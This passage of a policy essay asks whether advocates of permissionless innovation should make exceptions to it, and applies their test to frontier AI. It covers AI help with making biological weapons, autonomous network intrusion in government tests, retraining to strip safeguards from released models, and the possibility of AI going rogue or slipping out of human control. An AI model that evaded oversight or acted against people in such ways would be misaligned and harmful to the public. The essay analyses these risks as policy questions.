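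Treating the ruin of humanity as infinitely bad is harder to defend. Phillips-Robins points out that people routinely accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value, and it is hard to see why humanity should never do the same. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a hidden defect that harms millions. A regulator who cared only about the worst case would reject it. Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that harming millions of patients would not ruin humanity, but that means their rule covers few dangers.

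Enhanced pathogens fit the principle best, because a virus spreads by itself and can reach every country. Bazookas and airliners clearly fall outside it. Uranium is a doubtful case, because one bomb destroys a city but ruins the world only if it sets off a much larger war. Taleb and colleagues explicitly leave small amounts of nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, because experts have studied the dangers thoroughly and the damage stays local. This agrees quite well with Thierer's position on reactors, though Taleb and colleagues would become more cautious as the number of reactors grew.

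Taleb and colleagues disagree with Thierer about genetically modified crops. They want severe limits on them because modified plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. The crops also reach nearly everyone's diet, and by 2014 they made up almost 90 per cent of American maize. Thierer considers the delay of Golden Rice a clear example of precaution doing harm. People have eaten modified crops since the 1990s without any known disaster, but Taleb and colleagues do not accept this record as evidence against ruin. They would require a developer to show on theoretical grounds that the harm cannot spread, which is reasonable for a contagious virus but a very heavy burden for a new variety of rice.

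### When lawsuits cannot do the job

Permissionless innovation relies on correcting harm afterwards, so another way to find the exceptions is to ask when correction fails. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard answer in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984). He identified four factors that decide between lawsuits and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

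A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into mathematics. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

But a firm with assets *y*, which faces a lawsuit with probability *q* if it causes harm, will minimise

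*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

A firm ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets and any harm for which nobody will sue. If a firm worth $10 billion does work that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can lose no more than $10 billion, so its expected payment is at most $10 million, one-hundredth of the expected harm.

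This gap weakens the firm's incentive to invest in safety. A $50 million system that halved the risk would reduce expected harm to society by $500 million, but would reduce the firm's expected damages by only $5 million. A firm that cares only about money would not buy it. Larger damages awards would not change this, because the firm has nothing more to pay with.

Regulation has a weakness too, since officials cannot see each firm's circumstances. In Shavell's model they set one standard for everyone, which makes safe firms do too much and dangerous firms too little. Regulation is the better choice when firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or when the firms are much alike. In many intermediate cases, combining regulation with liability is best, with a standard lower than regulators would set without lawsuits. Adding liability to regulation achieves nothing when the threat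 of a lawsuit is very weak, as it may well be for a firm that faces 1 per cent of the harm.

A pathogen laboratory is close to the extreme case. No university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, which suggests that victims might never prove where a virus came from. A reactor owner could not pay for the worst accidents either, and someone who develops cancer twenty years after one will struggle to show that radiation caused it.

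Shavell's argument concerns accidents, so it needs a small extension to cover bazookas and bomb material. Punishment, like damages, has a limit. A person who expects to die in an attack has nothing left for a court to take, and few bazooka owners could compensate even one bereaved family. The same is true of someone with a kitchen knife, but licensing every cook would cost far too much for the small risk each one poses, while registering a few bazooka owners is cheap.

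Airliners fit the principle least well. A large manufacturer and its insurers can usually pay for a crash, and investigators usually find the cause, so the threat of lawsuits should provide much of the incentive to build safe planes. Shavell's model would then support an approval system with fairly modest standards. This is close to the view of Thierer, who accepts approvals but complains that they are slow.

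Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from an old English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*. The court held that anyone who keeps something dangerous on his land does so at his own peril and must pay for the damage if it escapes. Johnson observes that everyone bears a risk of killing millions, since no award of damages could shift the burden back to the person who took the risk.

#### Insurance instead of permits

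A light-touch advocate might accept all this and still prefer compulsory insurance to a licence. Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they have too little money to pay for the harm they do. Such people have no reason to buy insurance against debts they would never pay, so the government has to require it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about AI that draws on older industries, reports strong evidence from environmental cases that firms behave this way and that insurance mandates can help.

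Suppose the $10 billion firm had to carry $200 billion of insurance. The premium would have to be at least $200 million to cover the insurer's expected loss. Halving the risk would cut that minimum by $100 million, so the $50 million safety system would now pay for itself, provided the insurer could check that it worked.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks nuclear power already shows how this can work, and recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers. He defends the legal cap on reactor owners' liability, arguing that bankruptcy caps every company's liability anyway. If the law sets the cap well above what a company owns and requires it to insure up to that level, the company bears more of the cost than it would without a cap. That is a good answer to the complaint that the Price–Anderson Act simply shields the industry, as long as the required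 cover is that high.

The insurers also inspect reactors. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join an industry safety body, which once helped get a chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. Advocates who distrust officials should find this attractive. But compulsory insurance is still regulation in advance, and Trout does not claim it can replace other regulation. No insurer could pay for a severe pandemic, so the original problem remains for the most dangerous laboratories.

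The main problem with Shavell's principle, for someone who favours permissionless innovation, is that it applies so broadly. Shavell noted that even large firms can often do more harm than they could pay for. A delivery-drone company with $200,000 in the bank could not pay for a single death, so the principle could justify insurance mandates or safety rules for thousands of small companies that Thierer wants to leave alone. An advocate can answer that Shavell assumed a regulator who tries to minimise total costs, whereas real agencies have budgets and reputations to protect. That objection supports allowing a rule only when the possible harm far exceeds the ability to pay, but it doesn't justify ignoring the gap altogether.

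### Weapons that cannot spare the innocent

Some libertarians would rather not weigh harms against benefits at all. Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, starts from the rule that nobody may use violence against a person who has not used or threatened it first. A man may fight a thief, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. Because nobody can aim a nuclear weapon at the guilty alone, as one can a rifle, Rothbard argues that it has no legitimate use and concludes that its very existence is wrong. He mentions rockets and germ warfare in the same passage and extends the point to ordinary aerial bombs.

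This argument does not depend on probabilities, and it applies however virtuous the bomb's owner is. It explains why even people who oppose every other form of gun control usually object to private ownership of a hydrogen bomb. Libertarians disagree among themselves, though. Mises Daily's *The Justice and Prudence of War* places them on a spectrum from Leonard Peikoff, who defended using nuclear weapons against civilian targets, to Robert LeFevre, who rejected all violence, even in self-defence.

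Rothbard was writing mainly about governments at war. *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (Block and Block 2000) applies his rule to private owners and reaches very different results from Thierer's. A person may own a bazooka, a tank or a battleship because he can aim it, but he may not own a nuclear bomb in a city. The limit depends on how crowded the place is, because the owner must be able to confine the damage. A thousand people spread evenly over Jupiter could each own an atom bomb, while people in a world as crowded as a full telephone booth could not even own pistols.

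Block and Block find uranium a harder case. They ask whether a ban on complete bombs should also apply to a bomb whose trigger is a mile away, since a determined criminal can easily travel that distance. But if the government bans the separate parts, it will end up banning stockpiles of copper, zinc and uranium, which they call "a manifest absurdity". They leave such cases to context and to what a reasonable person would think. So a strict follower of Rothbard might reject the best-known exception in Thierer's book, private uranium.

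Block and Block also allow reactors, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. They admit that all of these could harm innocent people, but say that none is a weapon. They thought nobody could regard an aircraft as a weapon, kamikaze planes aside, but hijackers used four airliners as weapons the following year.

The distinction matters to a court judging someone's guilt, but much less to people who might die of an escaped virus, which would kill them whether or not anyone meant it as a weapon. Block and Block come close to conceding this when they discuss an art lover who keeps a live nuclear bomb for contemplation. They decide the question by the neighbours' reasonable fear rather than the owner's peaceful intentions. People living near a virus laboratory could object on the same grounds.

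### What governments can find and count

A more practical possible explanation is that advocates accept controls on things that are physical and easy to track. Uranium comes from a limited number of mines and passes through large plants, bazookas have serial numbers, and airliners and power stations are hard to hide. A regulator can count these, inspect them and notice when one goes missing. Controls on ideas or software are much harder to enforce and affect many more people.

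Thierer's own hurdles include whether officials can feasibly control a technology, and the cost of running a system is one of Shavell's four factors. Feasibility also helps explain why biosecurity advocates have found it easiest to agree on orders for synthetic DNA. An inspector cannot count viruses as she would fuel rods, but a DNA order usually has a name and an address on it.

Being easy to track is not enough to justify an exception, because cows and pianos are easy to track too. A danger is also no smaller for being hard to track. A government can use the rule to judge which controls will work, but it needs some other reason to want one.

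### Old controls and new ones

A less flattering explanation is that advocates accept the controls they grew up with and resist new ones. The US government has certified aircraft since the 1920s, controlled uranium since the 1940s, and required owners to register bazookas since 1968. When Thierer introduces his two examples, he observes only that governments restrict them, without showing that they meet his conditions.

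Someone might honestly accept old rules more readily than new ones, because after several decades people know roughly what it is like to live with a rule. Uranium licensing, for example, has not stopped hospitals from using nuclear medicine. The effects of a new rule are harder to predict. But Thierer cannot rely much on this argument, because he also argues that nobody can see what a restriction has prevented. That would apply to the old controls on uranium as much as to the old ban on commerce over the ARPAnet.

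Habit explains Thierer's two examples better than the whole group. Reactor licensing and drug approval are both old, and he attacks how the government runs them. Ridley wants tighter control of virology, Crawford would accept a narrow ban on some experiments, and many pro-innovation figures signed the 2026 letter asking for a new law on DNA screening. If these people only wanted to keep familiar rules, they would have opposed the new ones.

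A simpler defence is that Thierer offered a rule of thumb. He writes in his table that precaution "might" make sense, and nobody should expect a few pages in a policy book to give exact instructions. Stirling makes the general point that no wording of a legal principle, whether it concerns proportionality or cost-effectiveness, can decide cases without further methods and procedures.

Stirling, however, was defending the precautionary principle against people who call it too vague. Critics of precaution cannot fairly use his argument to defend their own rule while rejecting it as a defense of precaution. In his notes, Thierer cites an article by the legal scholar Jonathan Adler that mocks precaution in its title as "A Principle without Principle".

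A rule of thumb should also be roughly right in familiar cases. Four of Thierer's conditions meet this standard if treated as factors to weigh, since they separate a nuclear bomb from a creepy gadget fairly easily. But requiring high probability makes the rule worse, because it counts against control in every accepted case. Thierer would do better to multiply the probability of the harm by its size than to require that the probability be high.

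### The closest fit

The table compares the candidates by whether each would support some control in advance.

| | Uranium | Bazookas | Enhanced pathogens | Large aircraft | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five conditions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No | Borderline |
| Ruin | Only if one bomb could lead to a world war | No | Yes | No | Not in small numbers |
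| Failure of liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Not until it is a bomb | No | Only as a weapon | No | No |
| Easy to track | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Shavell's account and ease of tracking tie for fitting the most cases. Shavell's principle is the stronger one because ease of tracking gives no reason to want the control, and his account already includes it under the cost of running the system. His account also explains both the default and the exceptions. Shavell thought that society should rely mainly on liability for ordinary risks, where the person responsible can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. That is very nearly what permissionless innovation means, and the exceptions begin where those two conditions don't hold.

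Thierer did not derive his list from Shavell, so this is a reconstruction, and he might not welcome the result. It would give him a sound reason for the controls on uranium and pathogens, and for registering bazookas. It would also commit him to regulating reactors in advance, though less strictly than the United States has, and to asking how much harm the makers and users of any new technology could do beyond what they could compensate for.

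## Does frontier AI meet the advocates' own test?

Thierer thinks very little AI meets the test. In 2019 he wrote that governments are right to restrict uranium and bazookas, but that it would be imprudent to ban all new AI on the grounds that it might one day lead to a "Terminator scenario", a war between people and machines.

Uranium controls are a poor comparison for a ban on all new AI. Governments restrict who may own uranium, a single dangerous material, but leave physicists free to study atoms. A ban on all new AI would be more like a ban on physics. The equivalent of uranium control would be to restrict AI systems with some specific dangerous ability, and Thierer's remark gives no reason to oppose that.

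He was more specific in his May 2022 Technology Liberation Front draft on AI policy. He wrote that autonomous weapons already met his test and some of the algorithms police use to profile people might, but the vast majority of AI did not. He expected most failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, so rules written in advance would often miss the real problems. But he also loosened the test by adding a direct threat to life and limb as a sixth condition and joining the list with "or". Read literally, the test would require only one of the six conditions, and a great deal of AI would qualify.

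### Thierer's 2023 study

Thierer made his fullest case in the R Street Institute study of June 2023. Three months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Thierer again reserves the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival. He accuses people who use it more loosely of "threat inflation", and worries that if every new technology counts as a possible weapon of mass destruction, the public will stop listening to warnings about the few that are. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether AI meets his test. The fifth condition requires only a catastrophe, and a pandemic that killed ten million people would be one even though humanity would survive it.

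He makes one large concession, that some precautionary regulation may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. He writes that everyone would agree the risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". Those are only three of his five conditions, and he does not ask whether a disaster is highly probable or immediate. If three conditions are enough for these weapons, it is hard to see why a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon should have to meet all five.

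Thierer answers partly that drones are easier to control, because they are physical objects that officials can track, whereas the core of an AI system is digital code. He quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who pointed out that uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and have few other uses. AI is built from data and computing power, which are easy to get and have many harmless uses. Thierer also thought that governments would never limit computing power while spending heavily to get more of it. Britain, for example, had just set aside £900 million for a supercomputer and a research facility.

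The argument that AI is hard to track applies to finished models, which anyone can copy onto a hard drive, but mostly fails for training new ones. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and very few companies can afford them. These data centres are easier to find than a university laboratory that alters viruses. Some opponents of AI regulation support export controls on the chips, so they evidently believe that governments can control the hardware.

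### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The study's main opponent is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

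Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Most people would never do it, but among billions a few would, and they would destroy cities. Arresting them afterwards would not help much. Bostrom argued that nobody should be confident that a technology this destructive is impossible, though he did not claim to know that it is possible. If it is, he saw two general ways to survive it: policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt before it happens, and a world government or something like it to stop states from using such weapons on each other.

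Thierer lists five measures that Bostrom proposes: stopping dangerous information from spreading, restricting access to materials, deterring wrongdoers, assessing risks more carefully, and setting up surveillance that could interrupt an attack. He concentrates on surveillance and raises serious objections to it. No global body could persuade every government to let it watch all scientific work in real time, and rogue states would cheat. Scientists who knew they were being watched might drop useful research, including research that makes people safer. A system powerful enough to watch everyone would also serve a dictator well. He quotes the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who calls global totalitarianism itself an existential risk.

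This is a good argument against worldwide surveillance but not against the hypothesis. If the urn does contain a black ball, the ball is just as dangerous however unpleasant the remedy is. Thierer partly accepts this, saying that deterrence, better risk assessment and restrictions on materials might have greater merit, at least for killer robots. Governments already take similar measures with uranium.

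Thierer makes a similar argument against international bans and pauses. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme. Russia has said it would ignore a ban on killer robots, and the United States, Britain, Israel and Australia have opposed one. A country that kept to a ban or pause could be defenceless against one that didn't. Enforcement could also be dangerous. Thierer discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm, probably made by the United States and Israel, that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. He fears that governments might sabotage each other's AI projects in the same way and start a wider conflict.

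These are strong reasons to doubt that a world regulator for AI would work, but they have much less force against a national law. The United States could require a handful of American companies to test their models for dangerous abilities without monitoring people's homes or needing Russia's agreement.

### Models or uses

Light-touch advocates also resist such a law because the same model can do both good and harm. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. They argue that governments should therefore regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans already answers to banking regulators, who know far more about lending than a new AI agency would.

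Lorica (2026), who writes a newsletter on data and AI, takes permissionless innovation as his default in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side" and would apply existing laws to AI in each industry. He doubts that lawmakers can define what they want to stop. For example, he asks whether a proposed pause on AI that improves the process of building better AI would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to speed up part of a training system. He finds it more practical to require laboratories to test internal models before using them to develop new ones, but asks who would decide what counts as safe enough.

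The AEI scholar Bronwyn Howell takes a milder position than the phrase "uses, not models" suggests. In September, she urged AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of leaving the problem to politicians (Howell 2026, *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*). In December, she argued that AI applications are already "out of the bottle" and have created vulnerabilities throughout the economy (Howell 2026, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*). She considers managing risk in the industries that use AI as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and says developers neither can nor should do it alone. Her argument supports more attention to uses but leaves room for some attention to models.

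Howell's point is strongest on computer security. A rule for AI developers can't protect an electricity company that never updates its software, but the company's regulator can make it install updates. Those updates would still help if a foreign developer released a dangerous model.

Regulating by industry works badly against someone who wants to start an epidemic, because terrorists don't belong to an industry that a regulator supervises. Rules about uses bind only people who are willing to obey them. More makes the same point about terrorists and the FDA, and the same answer applies here, because AI developers, like the owners of uranium mines, want to stay in business and so have reason to comply.

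Some writers therefore want rules that apply earlier, to the companies developing frontier models. A Lawfare article written soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for public oversight of how companies develop and release these models, arguing that the construction of an apartment building gets more oversight. The comparison is less helpful than it sounds, because builders have learned from centuries of collapses and fires, and nobody has a building code of that quality for AI. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large developers themselves, as governments regulate banks and insurers, because rules for particular models or uses may miss the most worrying risks. This should appeal to advocates who worry about start-ups, since small companies would be exempt. Officials also wouldn't have to rewrite the law for every new model.

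### When the forecasts are guesses

Advocates also have a historical reason to distrust rules based on dangers that nobody has seen. *Radical Optionality*, a work on governing AI under uncertainty, concedes that calls to regulate speculative AI risks look, "if you squint", a lot like the calls that led to overregulation of nuclear energy.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this distrust in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government needs to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and that nobody can justify any particular estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

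They consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a forecaster with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

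A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. So a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for an entire career without anyone being able to tell.

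Because extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to base such decisions on unfounded estimates. They favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction.

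That last claim is in tension with the rest. As one reader of the essay pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd to be confident about which policies would raise it.

In a longer reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), University of Utah law professor Matthew Tokson argues that governments have often acted on risks they could not measure, such as pandemics and climate change. Where a new technology has a more than trivial chance of causing a catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this means regulating AI.

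Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk roughly by breaking it into parts: the chances that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each part has some precedent. For example, existing AI systems have misbehaved, and invasive species have driven native ones extinct. But disagreements about each part compound when the parts are multiplied. If one person puts each part at 50 per cent and another at 10 per cent, their overall estimates are 12.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, a 125-fold difference.

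He also relies too heavily on expert opinion. He says most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, between 38 and 51 per cent did, depending on the question's wording. Maximin also has the threshold problem Phillips-Robins identified, because officials need a rough probability to tell which risks are trivial.

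Even so, Tokson is right on the main point. Estimates of the risk from a flu laboratory also differ by orders of magnitude, yet advocates such as Ridley and Crawford accept controls on that research, so uncertainty can't be a decisive objection to controls on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that viruses have escaped from laboratories, whereas no AI has come close to ending humanity. That distinction is fair, but it limits their argument to extinction, the risk they were writing about. People can test whether a model helps with weapons or breaks into networks, and by 2026 they had done so.

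### The five conditions in 2026

Nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe is *highly probable*. In biology, the best public experiment is fairly reassuring about older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Only 5.2 per cent of participants with AI access completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

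The novices with AI tended to get further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Only nine people across both groups finished the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

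Anthropic's view of its newer models is more worrying. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model above the company's lower weapons threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, where it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In November it reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

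The trial's result is compatible with the company's judgement, since a model can be a real help to someone who will still probably fail. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons. A company that earns money from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether the release is safe.

Help of this kind can matter a lot without making a disaster highly probable. Suppose that ten people a year try to cause a pandemic and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a pandemic is then about 1 per cent. If AI made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to nearly 10 per cent. If such a pandemic killed ten million people, AI would have added hundreds of thousands of expected deaths a year, but a strict reader of Thierer's test would call the harm improbable in both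 cases.

A biological weapon does plainly *tangible* harm. The harm from a computer attack is often intangible, since most victims lose data or money, but an attack that shuts down a hospital or a power station can kill people. Many other complaints about AI, such as biased answers or the decline of good writing, belong on the intangible side of Thierer's table.

The evidence has changed most since 2019 on whether the danger is *immediate*. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its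 Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal using the public version against a well-run company would have a much harder time. But Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Frontier AI can already attack networks, though it may be some time before it can replace weapons experts.

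Deaths are *irreversible*. A company can usually restore a damaged network from backups, but it can't make stolen data secret again. A pandemic would be *catastrophic*. A break-in at one company would not be, but simultaneous attacks on a whole country's power, water and hospitals might be, and nobody has tested whether a model could carry out such attacks.

| | AI in general | Help with biological weapons | Attacks on computer networks |
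|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | No | No | Attacks are, but a catastrophe isn't |
| Tangible | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Immediate | Mostly not | Partly: known weapons now, novel ones perhaps later | Yes |
| Irreversible | Mostly not | Yes | Partly |
| Catastrophic | Mostly not | Yes | Only if attacks are widespread |

AI in general largely fails the advocates' test for an exception, as Thierer says. AI's ability to help people make biological weapons meets the test about as well as privately held uranium or an enhanced virus does, though all three fail the probability condition. An advocate who accepts controls on uranium and enhanced viruses can't reject controls on this ability just because a catastrophe is improbable.

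### Can anyone recall a released model?

Irreversibility also depends on how a company releases its model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, people around the world can download copies, and no court or regulator can get them all back. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

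*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's two latest models as versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can get Mythos. Ordinary customers can therefore use a very capable model, which is what an advocate of permissionless innovation should want. But the arrangement works only while the weights stay secret, because someone who stole them could run the model without Fable's safeguards.

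In his 2022 draft, Thierer counted regulators' power to recall products among the existing remedies for AI failures. But regulators can't recall a model's weights after publication the way they can recall a faulty robot. Thierer came close to admitting this in the 2023 study, where he wrote that there is often no easy way to put the genie back in the bottle with technologies that have both good and bad uses. He meant this as a warning that controls would be difficult, but it is at least as good a reason to check a model for the most dangerous abilities before its developer publishes the weights, because a check after that is too late to make any difference.

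Such checks would have real drawbacks. Researchers and small companies rely on open models because they can study and adapt them without permission, and Narayanan and Kapoor give limits on open releases as an example of a sacrifice governments would struggle to justify. If a developer abroad published an equally capable model a few months later, a national rule would gain only those months, though they could be enough for companies to repair their software. The rule would not affect the great majority of open models, which have no such abilities.

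### Three conclusions an advocate might draw

Few people defend the blanket ban on AI that Thierer rejected in 2019, and nothing in the evidence from 2026 supports it. Tokson comes nearest to treating all AI as an exception, calling it a prime example of a technology that needs precaution. But even he praised a narrower measure, California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's letter also concerned only the most powerful systems.

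At the other extreme, an advocate might accept controls only on certain uses. Thierer takes this position, accepting controls on weapons and perhaps police profiling, and it is also Lorica's default. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to it because they oppose restrictions on development. Howell does not quite hold it, since she treats the risks of models and of industries as equally important.

The remaining option is to make an exception for certain capabilities, whatever uses the developer intends. Anthropic already does this by requiring stronger safeguards for models that pass its weapons thresholds, though under its own policy. The Carnegie proposal addresses similar dangers by regulating the companies most likely to create them. Crawford has not written a capability-based rule for AI, but one would fit his preference for narrow limits on the most dangerous pathogen experiments.

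An exception for capabilities fits the evidence best, at least for help with biological weapons. The case for including network attacks is weaker, because victims can recover from most of them and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Thierer could still object that officials would measure capabilities badly, or would start with weapons and end up licensing chatbots. But he has never treated the same worries as a reason to let private individuals keep uranium. They are good reasons to write the exception narrowly and review it often.

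## Do the exceptions cover misuse of AI but not misalignment?

An exception for dangerous capabilities leaves open whether it covers only misuse by people or also harm a model causes on its own. A model that can break into a power station's network is dangerous if a criminal directs it to, and also if it does so when nobody asked. Advocates of light-touch regulation have a reputation for worrying about misuse and dismissing the second risk, usually called loss of control.

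It is only partly true that advocates of permissionless innovation make exceptions for misuse of AI but not for misalignment. Most of the advocates who have written about loss of control think it unlikely or absurd, but some technology optimists take it very seriously. Several advocates who call misuse a real danger accept no new rule to prevent it.

### Ball's reply to a congressman

Dean Ball comes closest to making an exception for misuse but not misalignment. He is a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and opposes almost all AI regulation. His one exception is for catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He leaves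 out the possibility that an AI will itself want to kill or enslave people.

In the comments under the essay, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked why Ball doubted existential risk when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others had voiced safety concerns for years. Ball answered that researchers had made more progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, than many of them would have expected a decade earlier. He added that knowledge is scattered and that its owners want to guard it. For example, he said a chipmaker that uses AI agents will insist that its data never reach a rival, so developers and customers will limit what each agent knows. He also thinks the returns to intelligence are very high but not infinite, and says "doomers" often assume they are infinite.

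Scattered knowledge is a good reason to doubt that one all-knowing AI will run the world. It is less reassuring about the risk of a single disaster, because releasing a virus doesn't require knowing everything. The limits of intelligence aren't much reassurance either, since human terrorists are dangerous despite having limits too.

Ball conceded that an AI could plausibly design a virus capable of wiping out humanity, and he was glad that the remedy is strong biosecurity, which he supports anyway. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether a terrorist or a rogue AI placed it. Biosecurity therefore gives some protection against rogue AI, which Ball's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

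In a 2025 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at more than 80 per cent. He thought the odds of a model going rogue were low but not zero. He argued that an AI that wanted power would do better by creating wealth than by using force, because the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. The English East India Company is a counterexample, since it was a business that conquered much of India with its own army.

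Ball thinks the reputation is better than his fellow libertarians deserve. He writes that most of them deny that AI poses any catastrophic risks, which he defines as risks from misuse.

### Andreessen, R Street and Reason

In "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen considers five supposed risks of AI and accepts only misuse, agreeing that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He also complains that people who believe in this danger offer no testable hypothesis.

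But he does not accept a new control. Like Thierer, he thinks AI is too easy to get for the controls on nuclear material to work on it. He would enforce the laws that already forbid hacking and bioweapons, ban new harmful uses as people identify them, and use AI for defence. The firm still seems to like the argument, since in January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay.

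In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. A colleague put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden compared such warnings to the supposed Mayan prophecy about 2012. In *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, another R Street columnist, Greenhut, wrote that he wasn't sure how anyone had calculated those odds but did not like them.

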